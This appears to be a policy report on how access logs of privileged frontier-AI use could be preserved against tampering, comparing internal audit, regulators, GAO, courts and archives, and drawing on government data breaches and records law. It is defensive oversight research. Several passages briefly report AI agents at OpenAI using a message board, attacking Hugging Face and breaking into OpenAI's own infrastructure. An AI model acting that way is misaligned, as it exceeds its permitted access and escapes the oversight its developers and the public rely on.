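An internal audit function is a team of employees that checks whether a company's controls work. It normally reports to the board of directors or one of its committees, so that it doesn't depend on the managers it checks. Internal audit could be most useful before anything goes wrong. If auditors received a list of every account exempt from monitoring, they could ask, before the first night, why exec-07 was on it. They could also check that the log had no missing numbers, and read a sample of executives' sessions without asking their permission.

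Events at OpenAI suggest why a route around management matters. One internal team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, and another found related activity on 27 June, according to Jackson and Ford. The attack on Hugging Face came on 11 July, and OpenAI needed about another week to work out what was happening. The company had much of the evidence but didn't put it together in time. Months before the attack, two employees had warned top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). An audit team could have taken such a warning to the directors, who might have made the same choice.

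After the incident, OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the company's own review, Fortune (2026) reported. A board committee can protect evidence from a chief executive if it can read the log directly and only it can dismiss the head of audit. It offers much less protection if the chief executive sits on it or can replace its members. If a founder controls the votes that elect the board, the auditors ultimately depend on the founder too.

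These safeguards would work fairly well if a foreign intelligence service had stolen exec-07's credentials. The thieves would find it hard to alter the log, and the company's leaders would want the auditors to succeed. If the leaders themselves were responsible, the safeguards would mainly make a cover-up harder to keep secret. An executive might have to pressure an administrator, override the storage rules and dismiss the head of audit, and each step could alert someone. That could deter an opportunist, or give investigators enough warning to get a court order.

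An administrator who knows about the deletion is much less help if the takeover succeeds first, because the plotters then control the interior ministry and its police, and the administrator may have nobody safe to tell. If the developer had the only copy of the log, the evidence would be gone. A copy that the company's leaders couldn't reach would survive their order to delete it, if its custodian could also resist the new minister.

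## How safe would the records be with a government regulator?

US banks, brokerages and casinos already report suspicious activity and large cash transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. FinCEN's database supports criminal, tax and national security investigations. If developers had to send their access logs to a similar agency, a copy would survive even if an executive ordered the original deleted. But in November 2026 FinCEN disclosed that intruders had reached some of its systems (Otto, 2026, *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*).

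### The case for a regulator

A regulator could get complete records by law, without having to ask for each dataset as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI. A statute could require developers to send every log entry as soon as the software writes it, and let the regulator inspect the logging system and fine anyone who withheld entries. Someone who wanted to rewrite the question about the minister's signature would have seconds rather than weeks to do it. A legislature would have to create this power, which SB 53 doesn't give California's officials.

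The regulator's staff also don't work for the suspect, exec-07, who therefore can't dismiss them. But they would still need the developer's engineers to explain code names, and some of the staff may hope for jobs in the industry.

A government agency has to answer to other public bodies. A legislature can question its head, an inspector general can audit it, and a court can review its decisions. After intruders reached the networks the FBI uses to manage wiretaps, the Justice Department notified Congress, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026).

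Finally, a regulator that received every developer's log could track one person's use of several companies' models. An official planning to take over the interior ministry could ask one company's model about the law, another's about which officials might object, and a third's for a timetable, and each log might look harmless on its own.

Government officials increasingly help decide who gets privileged access. In July 2026, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the White House called participation voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). A regulator might therefore hold evidence about people its own government had approved, which is a serious weakness if the government itself is suspected of wrongdoing.

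### What a spy could learn without the prompts

Foreign intelligence services would want the logs even if developers sent only metadata, with no questions or answers. The entry from the first night would still show that exec-07 used a hardware key to reach a model without safeguards, with the policy check switched off. A spy who read that entry would know whose key to steal and that no automatic check would stop the thief from using it.

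Several months of entries would be even more useful. If four accounts used an unfamiliar model in March and sixty used it in May, the project is probably going well. An engineer whose access shrank from five projects to one might be resentful enough to recruit. Entries from government accounts could show which agencies rely on which models, and which agencies suddenly used them more before a military operation.

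Thefts from the FBI show that records can reveal sensitive information even without the content of communications. The bureau's wiretap network held logs from devices that record which numbers a phone calls but not the conversation. According to Security Magazine, these logs could still reveal the bureau's investigations and the targets of its surveillance. In a separate theft in September 2026, hackers took staff records that show which analysts work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance, according to *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster* (Sherman, 2026) compares that theft to giving a foreign adversary a gold mine.

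The danger would be greater if a foreign intelligence service had stolen exec-07's credentials. The service could use the regulator's copy of the log to see how much of its activity the developer had recorded. If the regulator also kept a list of who had consulted the log, the service could find out that investigators had started looking at the account.

Replacing names with codes helps, but a spy with other stolen files may be able to work out who the codes stand for. For example, an account that is inactive for the same two weeks as an employee's holiday probably belongs to that employee.

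### Break-ins at government stores

The most damaging precedent is the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency. In June 2015, OPM began notifying about 4 million current and former employees that their data might have been exposed, according to the National Guard. The intruders had also taken background investigation records with sensitive information on 21.5 million people, according to a notice from the 315th Airlift Wing. People seeking a security clearance have to list their relatives, foreign contacts and debts, so the files could help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to recruit. US officials suspected Chinese hackers.

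A congressional investigation found that the intruders used a contractor's credentials to get into OPM's systems in May 2014, about eleven months before OPM discovered them. OPM's director resigned, and the government created a new bureau for background checks and made the Pentagon responsible for securing the bureau's computers. Victims of the background-check theft got at least three years of credit and identity monitoring, which does little to protect them from foreign spies.

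To run those services, the Pentagon kept a file on people affected by the breach at its Defense Manpower Data Center, according to the Department of Defense's *Personnel Security Breach Notification and Mitigation Services Records* (2015). Intruders later broke into the same centre and went undetected for nine months, until July 2026. Whittaker (2026) reports in *What can we learn from the data breaches of FBI and Pentagon* that they stole unencrypted data, including Social Security numbers, on about 3 million current and former service members and their families. Nothing suggests that they took the file on OPM's victims. The centre holds more than 60 million records, but the hackers appear to have reached only a system for transferring files. The centre has since begun notifying victims.

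Hackers also used a minor part of a system to get into EDGAR, the database in which companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. That part let companies submit test filings to check that the system would accept them, and some used real, unpublished earnings. In a 2019 lawsuit, the SEC alleged that a hacker took such filings between May and October 2016 and passed them to traders, who made more than $4 million. The SEC fixed the flaw in 2016, but didn't realise until August 2017 that people might have traded on the stolen information. It later stopped collecting Social Security numbers and birth dates on several forms, and in 2025 it began requiring personal logins with multifactor authentication.

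A regulator of frontier AI could make the same mistake by guarding the main archive well but leaving recent entries readable on the server that receives them.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect other federal agencies from hackers, fared better when it was hacked in January 2024. Intruders got into its Chemical Security Assessment Tool through a flaw in a remote-access product, days after CISA had ordered other agencies to deal with flaws in that product. The tool held chemical plants' security plans and information about people whom the plants wanted checked for links to terrorism. The intruders had access for a few days at most. CISA found no evidence that they had taken anything, and said it had encrypted the data and kept the keys out of their reach. It took the tool offline and told users to change reused passwords. The tool still held these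 records even though the law behind the chemical security programme had expired six months earlier.

The Salt Typhoon intrusions, which became public in 2024, are less direct evidence. Hackers linked to the Chinese state spent months or longer inside the networks of American telephone companies and reached the companies' systems for court-ordered wiretaps. They took many customers' call records, listened in on a small number of people, and copied some information covered by surveillance orders. In January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the law required carriers to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November.

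The companies held these records, so the case shows little about how well agencies protect data. It does show the danger of making many companies build an access route for the government, because an intruder may use that route too. Developers could avoid this danger by sending the regulator copies of the records without letting it log in to their systems.

The direct comparison is a breach of the FBI's own wiretap network. The bureau opened an inquiry into abnormal activity there on 17 February 2026, and CPO Magazine reports that the intruders got in through a third party. They may have taken surveillance data and personal information. It isn't publicly known how long they had access. The FBI opened a criminal investigation and moved to tighten its security.

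### When intruders change or block records

Hackers could alter a regulator's records as well as steal them. In 2025, hackers breached the electronic filing system of the US federal courts, which holds sealed documents as well as public ones. *Drug Cartels Are the New APTs* (Uren, 2025) treats the breach as another example of agencies learning that hackers can steal their sensitive but unclassified information. According to CPO Magazine, suspected Russian state-backed hackers also tried to alter the dockets of cases involving people from Russia and other Eastern European countries. It isn't publicly clear how long they had access. The courts responded by restricting access to sensitive documents.

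A similar worry arose in November 2026 over the FBI's national crime database, which police use to check for warrants. A former FBI official warned that attackers could threaten the accuracy of its records as well as their secrecy (Stevenson, 2026, *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach*). An intruder who reached a regulator's copy of the access log might delete the eleven nights, or add a twelfth to frame somebody. If the developer had already sent hashes of the log to a newspaper and a court, comparing the log with those hashes would reveal either change.

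FinCEN had a different problem, in that one way of sending reports stopped working for some banks. Greig (2026) reports in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* that FinCEN took some systems offline, and that investigators had found no evidence by late November that anyone had breached its main databases of bank reports or company ownership. But affected filers with reports due from 18 November got until 30 December to submit them, according to Markovic (2026) in *US agency tracking money laundering is latest casualty in string of federal*. If a developer's deposits of log entries stopped for six weeks, all eleven nights could fall into the gap, and the company would have the only copy.

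FinCEN kept a telephone hotline open for urgent reports. A regulator could likewise take hashes by phone, since a 64-character hash is short enough to read aloud. It could then detect later changes to the delayed entries, but it could not use the hashes to restore the originals.

Agencies might protect the records better on classified networks, but fewer investigators could read records kept there. When hackers breached an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in November, a person familiar with the matter said that classified systems were unaffected (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*).

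### Are private firms any safer?

Private firms have suffered breaches just as bad. DISA Global Solutions, a Texas company that screens employees, failed to notice an intruder from 9 February to 22 April 2024. The breach affected more than 3.3 million people, and DISA took about a year to start telling them, according to Biometric Update's *Employee screening company breach exposed PII of more than 3 million*. Dataconomy reports that the company also admitted it couldn't determine exactly which records the hacker had taken. Hackers were in the Starwood hotel chain's reservation database for four years, far longer than at OPM or the Pentagon, before the chain's new owner, Marriott, found them in 2018.

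AI developers have had break-ins too. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and stolen details of its technology, and that the company had not told the public or the FBI. Outsiders have since gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos through a contractor, and in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into OpenAI's infrastructure.

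Counting known breaches would be unfair to government, because federal agencies have to tell Congress about major incidents, whereas a company that loses trade secrets may be able to keep quiet. The public record therefore doesn't show that an agency is more likely than a developer to lose a given log, though it does show that agencies lose a great deal at once when they are breached.

Suppose five developers each keep their own log, and each has an independent 5% chance of having it stolen in a given year. On average, thieves steal 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 logs a year. If one regulator holds all five logs and has a 5% chance of a breach that exposes them all, the average is still 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. But the chance of losing all five in one year rises from 0.05⁵, about one in three million, to one in twenty.

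The actual comparison is less favourable to the regulator, because developers would also keep their own logs, so the regulator's copy would add a risk without removing the existing one. A store of every developer's logs would also attract more capable attackers. But one flaw in a product that all five developers use could expose all of them at once, so their separate stores are safer than the calculation suggests only if their systems differ.

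### How the SEC's trading record shed its names

The SEC has already faced this problem with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of orders and trades in US stocks and options. On 6 May 2010, share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Regulators needed months to reconstruct what had happened, because the records were scattered across exchanges and brokers in different formats. In 2012 the SEC required the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build the audit trail, which would track every order from start to finish. They run it jointly, and SEC staff can search it.

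The original design also included customers' names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers. Brokers, senators and civil liberties groups objected that this would make the database a prime target for hackers, and the EDGAR breach strengthened their argument. Some critics, including the SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, also objected to the government watching the trades of millions of people who weren't suspected of wrongdoing.

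The SEC reduced the personal data required in two steps. In 2020 it let the operators leave out Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers. Instead, a broker converts the customer's Social Security number into a coded value, and the system turns that value into a customer code. The same person gets the same code at every broker, so regulators can follow one trader across the market without storing the number. In February 2025 the SEC dropped the requirement to report names, addresses and years of birth for most American customers. If a pattern looks suspicious, regulators can ask the broker who the customer is.

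Access logs could use the same method. If the person logged as exec-07 also had an account at a second developer, both companies could report that person under the same code, and the regulator could connect the sessions without holding a list of names that a spy could steal.

The method has two weaknesses here. A developer may have a strong reason to hide its chief executive's name, whereas a broker usually has little reason to hide a customer's, so someone outside the company would need an encrypted copy of the list that links codes to people. The text of the sessions is also much more revealing than a stock order. For example, removing the name from a draft letter appointing a new police chief does little to disguise what the user is planning.

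### Storing less

What thieves could learn depends on how much the regulator can read, and so does what investigators could learn without the developer's help.

| What the regulator stores | What thieves would get | What investigators could do |
|---|---|---|
| The full, readable log | Everything, including the timetable for the takeover | Read all eleven nights at once |
| Metadata with coded names | Busy projects, working hours and patterns of access | Spot a pattern across developers, then seek the names and text |
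| An encrypted full log, with the key elsewhere | The size and time of each deposit | Read everything once they get the key |
| Hashes and entry counts only | The amount of activity | Prove that someone altered the developer's copy, but not recover the original |

If an entry contained only an account name and a time, a thief could work it out from its hash. With 500 accounts and 86,400 seconds in a day, there are 43.2 million possible entries for each day. A thief who had every hash in the chain could test all of those entries on an ordinary computer in about a minute and find the match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it. It would have to keep those numbers in the log, because nobody could check the hashes without them.

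An encrypted copy is more useful than hashes alone, because it preserves what exec-07 asked. After the Pentagon breach, Whittaker advised keeping the keys entirely separate from the data, as CISA says it had done with the chemical plants' records. Developers could also send deposits of the same size at the same time every day, so that a thief couldn't tell a busy week from a quiet one. Even then, thieves can keep an encrypted file for years and wait for someone to lose the key.

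Whittaker also warns against keeping sensitive data for long periods. One victim of the Pentagon breach had retired from the Air Force in the early 2000s. But deleting entries after a few months would help anyone preparing a takeover slowly. The regulator could keep the hashes indefinitely and delete the encrypted text after several years, unless a court has ordered it to preserve a particular account's entries.

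The main drawback of encryption is that a regulator who can't read the log can't notice anything suspicious in it, so somebody else would have to report the eleven nights. Coded metadata would let the regulator spot some warning signs, such as an account with a standing exemption using an unrestricted model every night for a week and a half, but thieves could read that metadata too. A reasonable compromise would be to give the regulator the encrypted log, the hashes and only the few readable fields it needs for such checks, and to keep the key somewhere else.

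With that arrangement, most hackers who broke into the regulator would learn little. It protects less against an official who can give the regulator orders, because the official could have the encrypted logs deleted without needing the key.

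## Who can keep the records when the executive branch is itself under suspicion?

Richard Nixon could give orders like that, and he had recordings that incriminated him. From 1971, microphones in the Oval Office taped his conversations automatically. The Secret Service, which also guarded him, ran the system and stored the tapes. Few people knew about the tapes until July 1973, when a former aide revealed them to the Senate committee investigating Watergate, a scandal that began with a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices.

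The committee sued for the tapes and lost because the judges found it hadn't shown a strong enough need for them. Archibald Cox, a special prosecutor gathering evidence for a grand jury, had a better claim. Nixon had Cox dismissed in October 1973 for refusing to drop his demand for the tapes, but the outcry forced Nixon to accept a successor, Leon Jaworski, who pursued the same evidence. In July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes Jaworski wanted. On one of them, Nixon approved a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation. He resigned sixteen days after the ruling.

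The order worked because Nixon obeyed it and most of the recordings still existed. One tape has a gap of 18½ minutes, in which the court's experts found at least five separate erasures. Nobody has recovered the conversation or established who erased it.

### How Congress took the tapes

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026), Nixon made an agreement after resigning with the Administrator of General Services, whose agency then ran the national archives. The tapes and more than 40 million pages of records would go to California in Nixon's custody, and the tapes could eventually be destroyed. Earlier presidents had also kept their papers. But Congress quickly passed the Presidential Recordings and Materials Preservation Act of 1974, which overrode the agreement and required the Administrator to take "complete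 possession and control".

Nixon sued, and in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977) the Supreme Court upheld the law. The justices held that Congress could replace a "hit-or-miss approach" to such records by giving them to "trusted and disinterested professionals". They also thought it highly relevant that these professionals worked in the executive branch, so the president's papers would not pass to another branch of government. A later court ruled that the law had taken Nixon's property, and the Justice Department settled with his estate for $18 million in 2000.

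The justices' second point raises a problem for anyone choosing who should keep the records of a power grab. Archivists in the executive branch were a safe choice for Nixon's tapes because Nixon had left office. They would be a much riskier choice if the suspect were still president and could give them orders.

### Custody while the president is in office

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 made the official records of future presidents public property. A president must document decisions and preserve the records, and may destroy them only in narrow circumstances. When the president leaves office, custody passes to the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives. The public must wait at least five years to see the records, and the president can restrict some categories for up to 12. Courts, congressional committees and the current president can sometimes get them sooner,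 though a former president can claim that some are privileged.

The weak point of the Presidential Records Act is that presidents have exclusive control of their own records while in office. According to Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional*, they also have almost unreviewable discretion to exempt diaries and notes from the Act by labeling them personal.

Suppose a president had ordered the eleven nights, and the finished timetable was in a White House file. The Act would forbid shredding it, but the president, who is the suspect, would be responsible for complying. The Archivist would get the file only when the president left office, which might never happen after a successful takeover.

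### The 2026 dispute over the Act

On 1 April 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a Justice Department office whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, concluded that the whole Act was unconstitutional and that the president "need not further comply with its dictates". No sitting president had taken that position before.

OLC argued that Congress never had the power to pass the Act. Presidents had owned their papers for most of American history and Congress had not interfered, which OLC read as a sign that it couldn't. OLC also rejected each possible source of that power it considered. It found no valid legislative need that would justify the Act under Congress's power to investigate. Congress's authority over agencies does not extend to the president's own office, OLC said, and its control of spending does not let it regulate another branch. The Constitution also allows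 laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out the government's powers, but in OLC's view the Act restricts the president's powers instead of helping to carry them out.

OLC also argued that the Act strengthens Congress at the president's expense. It read the 1977 decision as approving only the seizure of one president's papers in extraordinary circumstances, and said the decision was wrong anyway. The administration also told the courts that keeping all these records is a burden and could discourage advisers from speaking frankly, according to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026).

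Critics reply that OLC overlooked an obvious source of power, the constitutional clause that lets Congress make rules for government property. As Just Security points out, OLC itself told Congress in 1978 that work government employees produce as part of their duties is government property, and that Congress could extend this principle to the president. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Act gives Congress no right to see a sitting president's records. Even if the provision on Congress's access to former presidents' records were invalid, a court could strike down only that provision and keep the duty to preserve records.

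Just Security also objects to OLC's narrow reading of the 1977 decision. If Congress had to wait for evidence that a president was destroying records, it would probably act too late to save them. That problem would be worse with an access log, because someone can delete a log far faster than they can destroy 40 million pages.

Some of OLC's sympathisers would accept a narrower law. NPR reports that Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who worked in George W. Bush's administration, believes Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" preservation statute. He objects to the parts of the Act that give Congress automatic access to the records and presume that the public will eventually see them. On that view, a law that required someone to store access logs would be easier to defend if it gave Congress no automatic right to read them.

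The White House issued its own retention guidance after the OLC opinion, and groups of historians and press-freedom advocates sued. On 20 May Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington found that the guidance probably broke the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). The guidance allowed for some government business on personal devices but didn't provide for preserving those messages, although the Act requires officials to copy or forward them to an official account within 20 days. It also didn't describe how the White House would preserve the president's and vice president's own records, or mention consulting the Archivist before staff destroyed records on the president's instruction.

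Bates issued a preliminary injunction requiring the White House, the president's and vice president's offices, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to comply with the Act. The injunction does not apply to Donald Trump or JD Vance personally. If a president used a chatbot alone on a private phone, an order like this might not protect the record of the conversation.

The administration appealed, and in August lawmakers, national security veterans and former Archivists filed briefs defending the injunction (American Oversight, *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court*, 2026). At a hearing on 16 October, judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, pressed the government's lawyer to name a limit on the president's authority over these records. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* and Hallas's *Appeals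 court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (2026) both describe tough questioning. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December, and the case may go to the Supreme Court.

### A president's conversations with a chatbot

The dispute already affects AI records. In December 2025, Trump reportedly spent hours in the Oval Office talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in late October 2026, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia wrote to Trump about such conversations. They argued that the Presidential Records Act covers whatever Trump and his staff type into a chatbot for official purposes, as well as the chatbot's answers.

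Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on how the White House retains these inputs and outputs, how it detects staff who break the rules, and who can access the data. They also asked about its contracts with AI companies, which could provide for zero data retention. But both are ranking members, the most senior minority-party members of their committees, and could not issue a subpoena on their own.

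Federal agencies have somewhat clearer instructions. The National Archives advises them to keep AI use and its results as records if they rely on it in making decisions, use it to conduct official business or put the results into an agency system. But each agency decides when personal convenience becomes official business, as Wilkinson notes. If an official had been behind the eleven nights, the draft letters of appointment would be hard to call anything but official business. The earlier questions about who may sign for an absent minister could pass for private curiosity, and the official's own agency would decide whether they were.

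### What auditors could learn about DOGE

A closer parallel to an access log comes from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Trump created it in January 2025 and ordered agencies to give it full and prompt access to their unclassified records and computer systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, then tried to find out what DOGE staff could do in those systems and what they had done.

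GAO's auditors made fair progress at the Treasury, where they identified 14 security controls that should have applied to DOGE's access to payment systems and checked the department's documentation against them. They found that the Treasury had mistakenly given a DOGE employee the power to change one system for a short time. Government Executive (2026), citing GAO's findings, reported that the employee didn't use the system during that time. Investigators of a suspected power grab would likewise need records of both what an account could do and what it did.

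On 14 April 2025, an IT employee at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, told Congress that DOGE staff had arrived in March, unlawfully entered the board's case management systems and possibly let foreign actors steal data. Two days later, the board agreed to take two staff from another agency as its DOGE team until 25 July. The Government Accountability Office's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) found no evidence that either of them used the board's systems between those dates, a period that does not include the alleged March access. Both had asked for access to seven human resources systems, and the board approved two of the requests, but neither picked up the laptop they needed.

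GAO did not look at anything before 16 April, to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general. Its finding therefore does not cover the whistleblower's claims, which concerned March and a different set of systems. The inspector general's investigation was still ongoing in July 2026.

The board had also deleted the two employees' accounts on the human resources systems in August 2025, before GAO asked to observe them, so GAO couldn't verify what the accounts had permitted. According to the board's paperwork, one of the accounts could create new users and purge documents. beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) repeats WIRED's conclusion that the board had eliminated the records of what DOGE staff accessed and when. GAO's wording is narrower. The board had kept the employees' main network accounts, which they needed to reach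 the other systems, and the logs for those accounts showed no sign-ins in the period GAO reviewed.

Developers should copy every permission change into the access log, so that the exec-07 account's exemption would stay on record even if someone deleted the account.

GAO learned much less in its review of six agencies, which it published on 29 September 2026 after 18 months of work. According to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Department of Education, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the SEC reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems in total. These four agencies didn't give GAO enough information to determine the level of access, such as whether team members could see personal data or modify records. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs didn't respond to GAO's questions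 about access.

Much of what GAO received was incomplete. According to GAO's summary, the Department of Education supplied signed rules of behaviour for five of its six DOGE team members and ignored repeated requests for the sixth. The SEC showed that one team member had undergone a background check in 2017, but wouldn't confirm that the person had passed it.

NOAA's general counsel refused on the grounds that GAO lacked the authority to conduct an audit at a ranking member's request. The CFPB, the SEC and the Department of Education refused by citing pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. GAO replied in the report that these reasons "do not alter or diminish GAO's statutory right of access", and that it had routinely obtained such information from these and other agencies and kept it confidential (Bracken, 2026, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*).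 The law also lets GAO begin a review on its own initiative, which weakens NOAA's objection.

Similar refusals have come from elsewhere. GAO's general counsel told staff in May that there had been "some outright denials", according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*. In August, GAO reported that the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff, had not responded to requests for DOGE employees' training records and financial disclosures.

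This shows that a right to see records is of little use while the executive branch has the only copy, though it doesn't show that DOGE staff misused the systems or that the agencies were hiding misconduct. If the systems had sent their access logs to GAO automatically from the first day, the agencies could still have argued about whether GAO was allowed to read them, but GAO would not have needed the agencies' help to find them.

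### Custodians the president does not control

A state could put a copy of the records in a court, in a legislative agency such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), or with an archivist whom the president can't easily dismiss. In the United States, all three still depend on the president in some way.

| | Federal court | GAO | National Archives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the judge or head? | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, with the Senate's consent, after a congressional commission suggests names | The president, with the Senate's consent |
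| Who can remove them? | Congress, by impeachment | Congress, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for certain causes | The president, who must give Congress reasons |
| Who provides the money? | Congress | Congress | Congress, though the White House budget office controls its release |
| Who enforces demands for records? | Marshals, who belong to the Justice Department | A court, if GAO sues | The attorney general, at the Archivist's request |

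The Archivist is the weakest of the three at present. Trump dismissed Colleen Shogan from the post in February 2025, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio became acting Archivist. If a president under suspicion did the same, a member of the president's own cabinet could control the evidence. Congress could let the president dismiss an Archivist only for misconduct, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect executive officials from dismissal.

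GAO's head, the comptroller general, is harder to remove and serves a single 15-year term. When DOGE proposed assigning a team to GAO in May 2025, GAO replied that it belonged to the legislative branch (GAO 2025). But Gene Dodaro's term as comptroller general ended in December 2025, and the president chooses his successor with the Senate's consent. A president could therefore wait for a vacancy and nominate a friendlier custodian. *Congress — not the president — should appoint the next GAO head* (Newhouse 2026) describes a coalition of groups from across the political spectrum that wants Congress to make the appointment.

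Budget cuts are another way to pressure GAO. Russell Vought, who runs the White House budget office, has questioned whether GAO should exist, according to the Daily Herald. In 2025, a House committee proposed cutting the agency's budget by about half. A small archive of encrypted logs would cost little to run, so Congress could pay for several years of storage in advance.

GAO relies on lawsuits to enforce its demands for records. AllGov's *Government Accountability Office (GAO)* recounts that it sued in 2002 for records of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney and lost. Judge John Bates ruled that the comptroller general had no standing to bring the case. Congress passed a law in 2017 confirming that GAO may sue agencies for records, but a takeover could still be complete before a court decides the case.

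GAO also couldn't punish a developer that stopped sending its logs. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that the comptroller general, who heads GAO, may not carry out the laws because Congress can remove him or her from office. An executive agency or a court would have to enforce the deposit rule, while GAO stored the logs. One advantage of this division is that a president who ordered the agency to stop enforcing the rule could interrupt new deposits but not delete old ones.

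Judges have the best protection against dismissal, and federal courts already supervise some sensitive records. When a wiretap order expires, investigators must bring the recordings to the judge who issued it. The judge seals them and decides who stores them. They must be kept for ten years, and after that they can be destroyed only on a judge's order. Prosecutors can't use the recordings as evidence unless the seal is intact or they can explain why it is missing. A similar rule for access logs would let a judge control who reads or deletes them without the court having to run the servers. Keeping the logs off the courts' own servers would be wise, because the courts' filing system was breached in 2025.

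But judges generally wait for someone to bring them a case. They also rely on the executive branch to enforce their orders against anyone who refuses to comply. Nixon obeyed in 1974, so this weakness stayed hidden. If a judge already had the log, the judge would still have the evidence even if the president refused to cooperate with the inquiry.

Unlike presidential papers, many access logs begin on a private company's servers, so Congress could require the developer to send a copy directly to a court or to GAO without having to ask the White House. OLC's objections to regulating the president's own office would not apply as easily to a rule for companies.

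Separation-of-powers concerns might return when someone tried to read the log. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), congressional committees wanted Trump's financial records from his accountants and banks, and the Supreme Court held that a request for a president's personal information raises these concerns even when a private company holds the information. A New York prosecutor sought records from the same accountants for a grand jury. The accountants gave records to both the prosecutor and the House only after Trump had left office.

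A suspect in the White House could therefore delay access to a log for years, even if the custodian kept it safe. The delay could be longer if officials had used the model on a classified network, because staff working for a court or auditor would then need security clearances, which the executive branch grants and can revoke.

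## Which oversight bodies may see logs of classified government use?

If an official had spent the eleven nights on a classified network, the developer might have no log to hand over. A developer can install its model on government computers that its staff can't reach, and the agency running those computers decides what they record. Other officials use models on the developer's servers, but often under zero data retention contracts, so the developer discards each question and answer. It may have billing records showing when an account was busy, but the ministry wouldn't appear in them.

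Agencies have a good reason to stop AI providers from storing their questions. The stored questions would include state secrets, and a thief could learn a lot from what intelligence officers had asked. The contract term binds only the provider, so an agency can still keep its own log. But with the provider barred, the agency is the only possible custodian, even when its own leaders are the suspects.

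Governments already use frontier models for some of their most sensitive work. Forethought notes that Anthropic's Claude was reportedly used in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help with targeting in the war with Iran. A developer can try to restrict such uses by contract, but without a log it has little way of knowing whether officials comply.

### What American overseers may see

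Six kinds of body oversee secret work by the US government. None of the main laws that give them access mentions logs of AI use, so each would have to argue that these logs are among the records it may already see.

| Body | What the law entitles it to | Who can refuse or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| House and Senate intelligence committees | Information on all intelligence activities, and any material about them on request | Agencies, to protect sources and methods; the president, for covert action |
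| House and Senate armed services committees | Notice within 48 hours of certain raids, strikes and cyber operations | The Pentagon, unless a majority votes for a subpoena |
| Inspectors general | All of their own agency's records | The head of the agency, in defence and intelligence |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most agency records | Intelligence agencies, for their core work |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Whatever it needs to rule on the surveillance it supervises | Nobody openly, but it relies on the government to report problems |
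| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Records on counterterrorism and privacy | The law excludes covert action |

The intelligence committees have the broadest formal right, since a log of an intelligence agency's AI use is clearly material about its activities. But the agency can invoke an exception for "sensitive intelligence sources and methods or other exceptionally sensitive matters". The committee could then subpoena the log, unless the president's party had the votes to stop it.

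A president can also restrict notice of a covert action, a secret operation to influence events abroad, to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior Democrat and Republican on each intelligence committee. Members at these briefings may have nobody to consult. After one on warrantless surveillance in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he couldn't fully evaluate the programme without staff or lawyers. A log of several thousand exchanges with an AI model would be even harder for a senator to evaluate alone.

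The law forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, so a president couldn't lawfully use this procedure to hide a takeover at home. But the other committee members might never learn that it had happened.

The Pentagon must tell the armed services committees about military operations after they take place and send them an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons. Neither requirement would give the committees logs of someone using an AI model to plan an operation. The annual defence bill, which they write, gives them more power. It could require the Pentagon to keep such logs and withhold money until it did.

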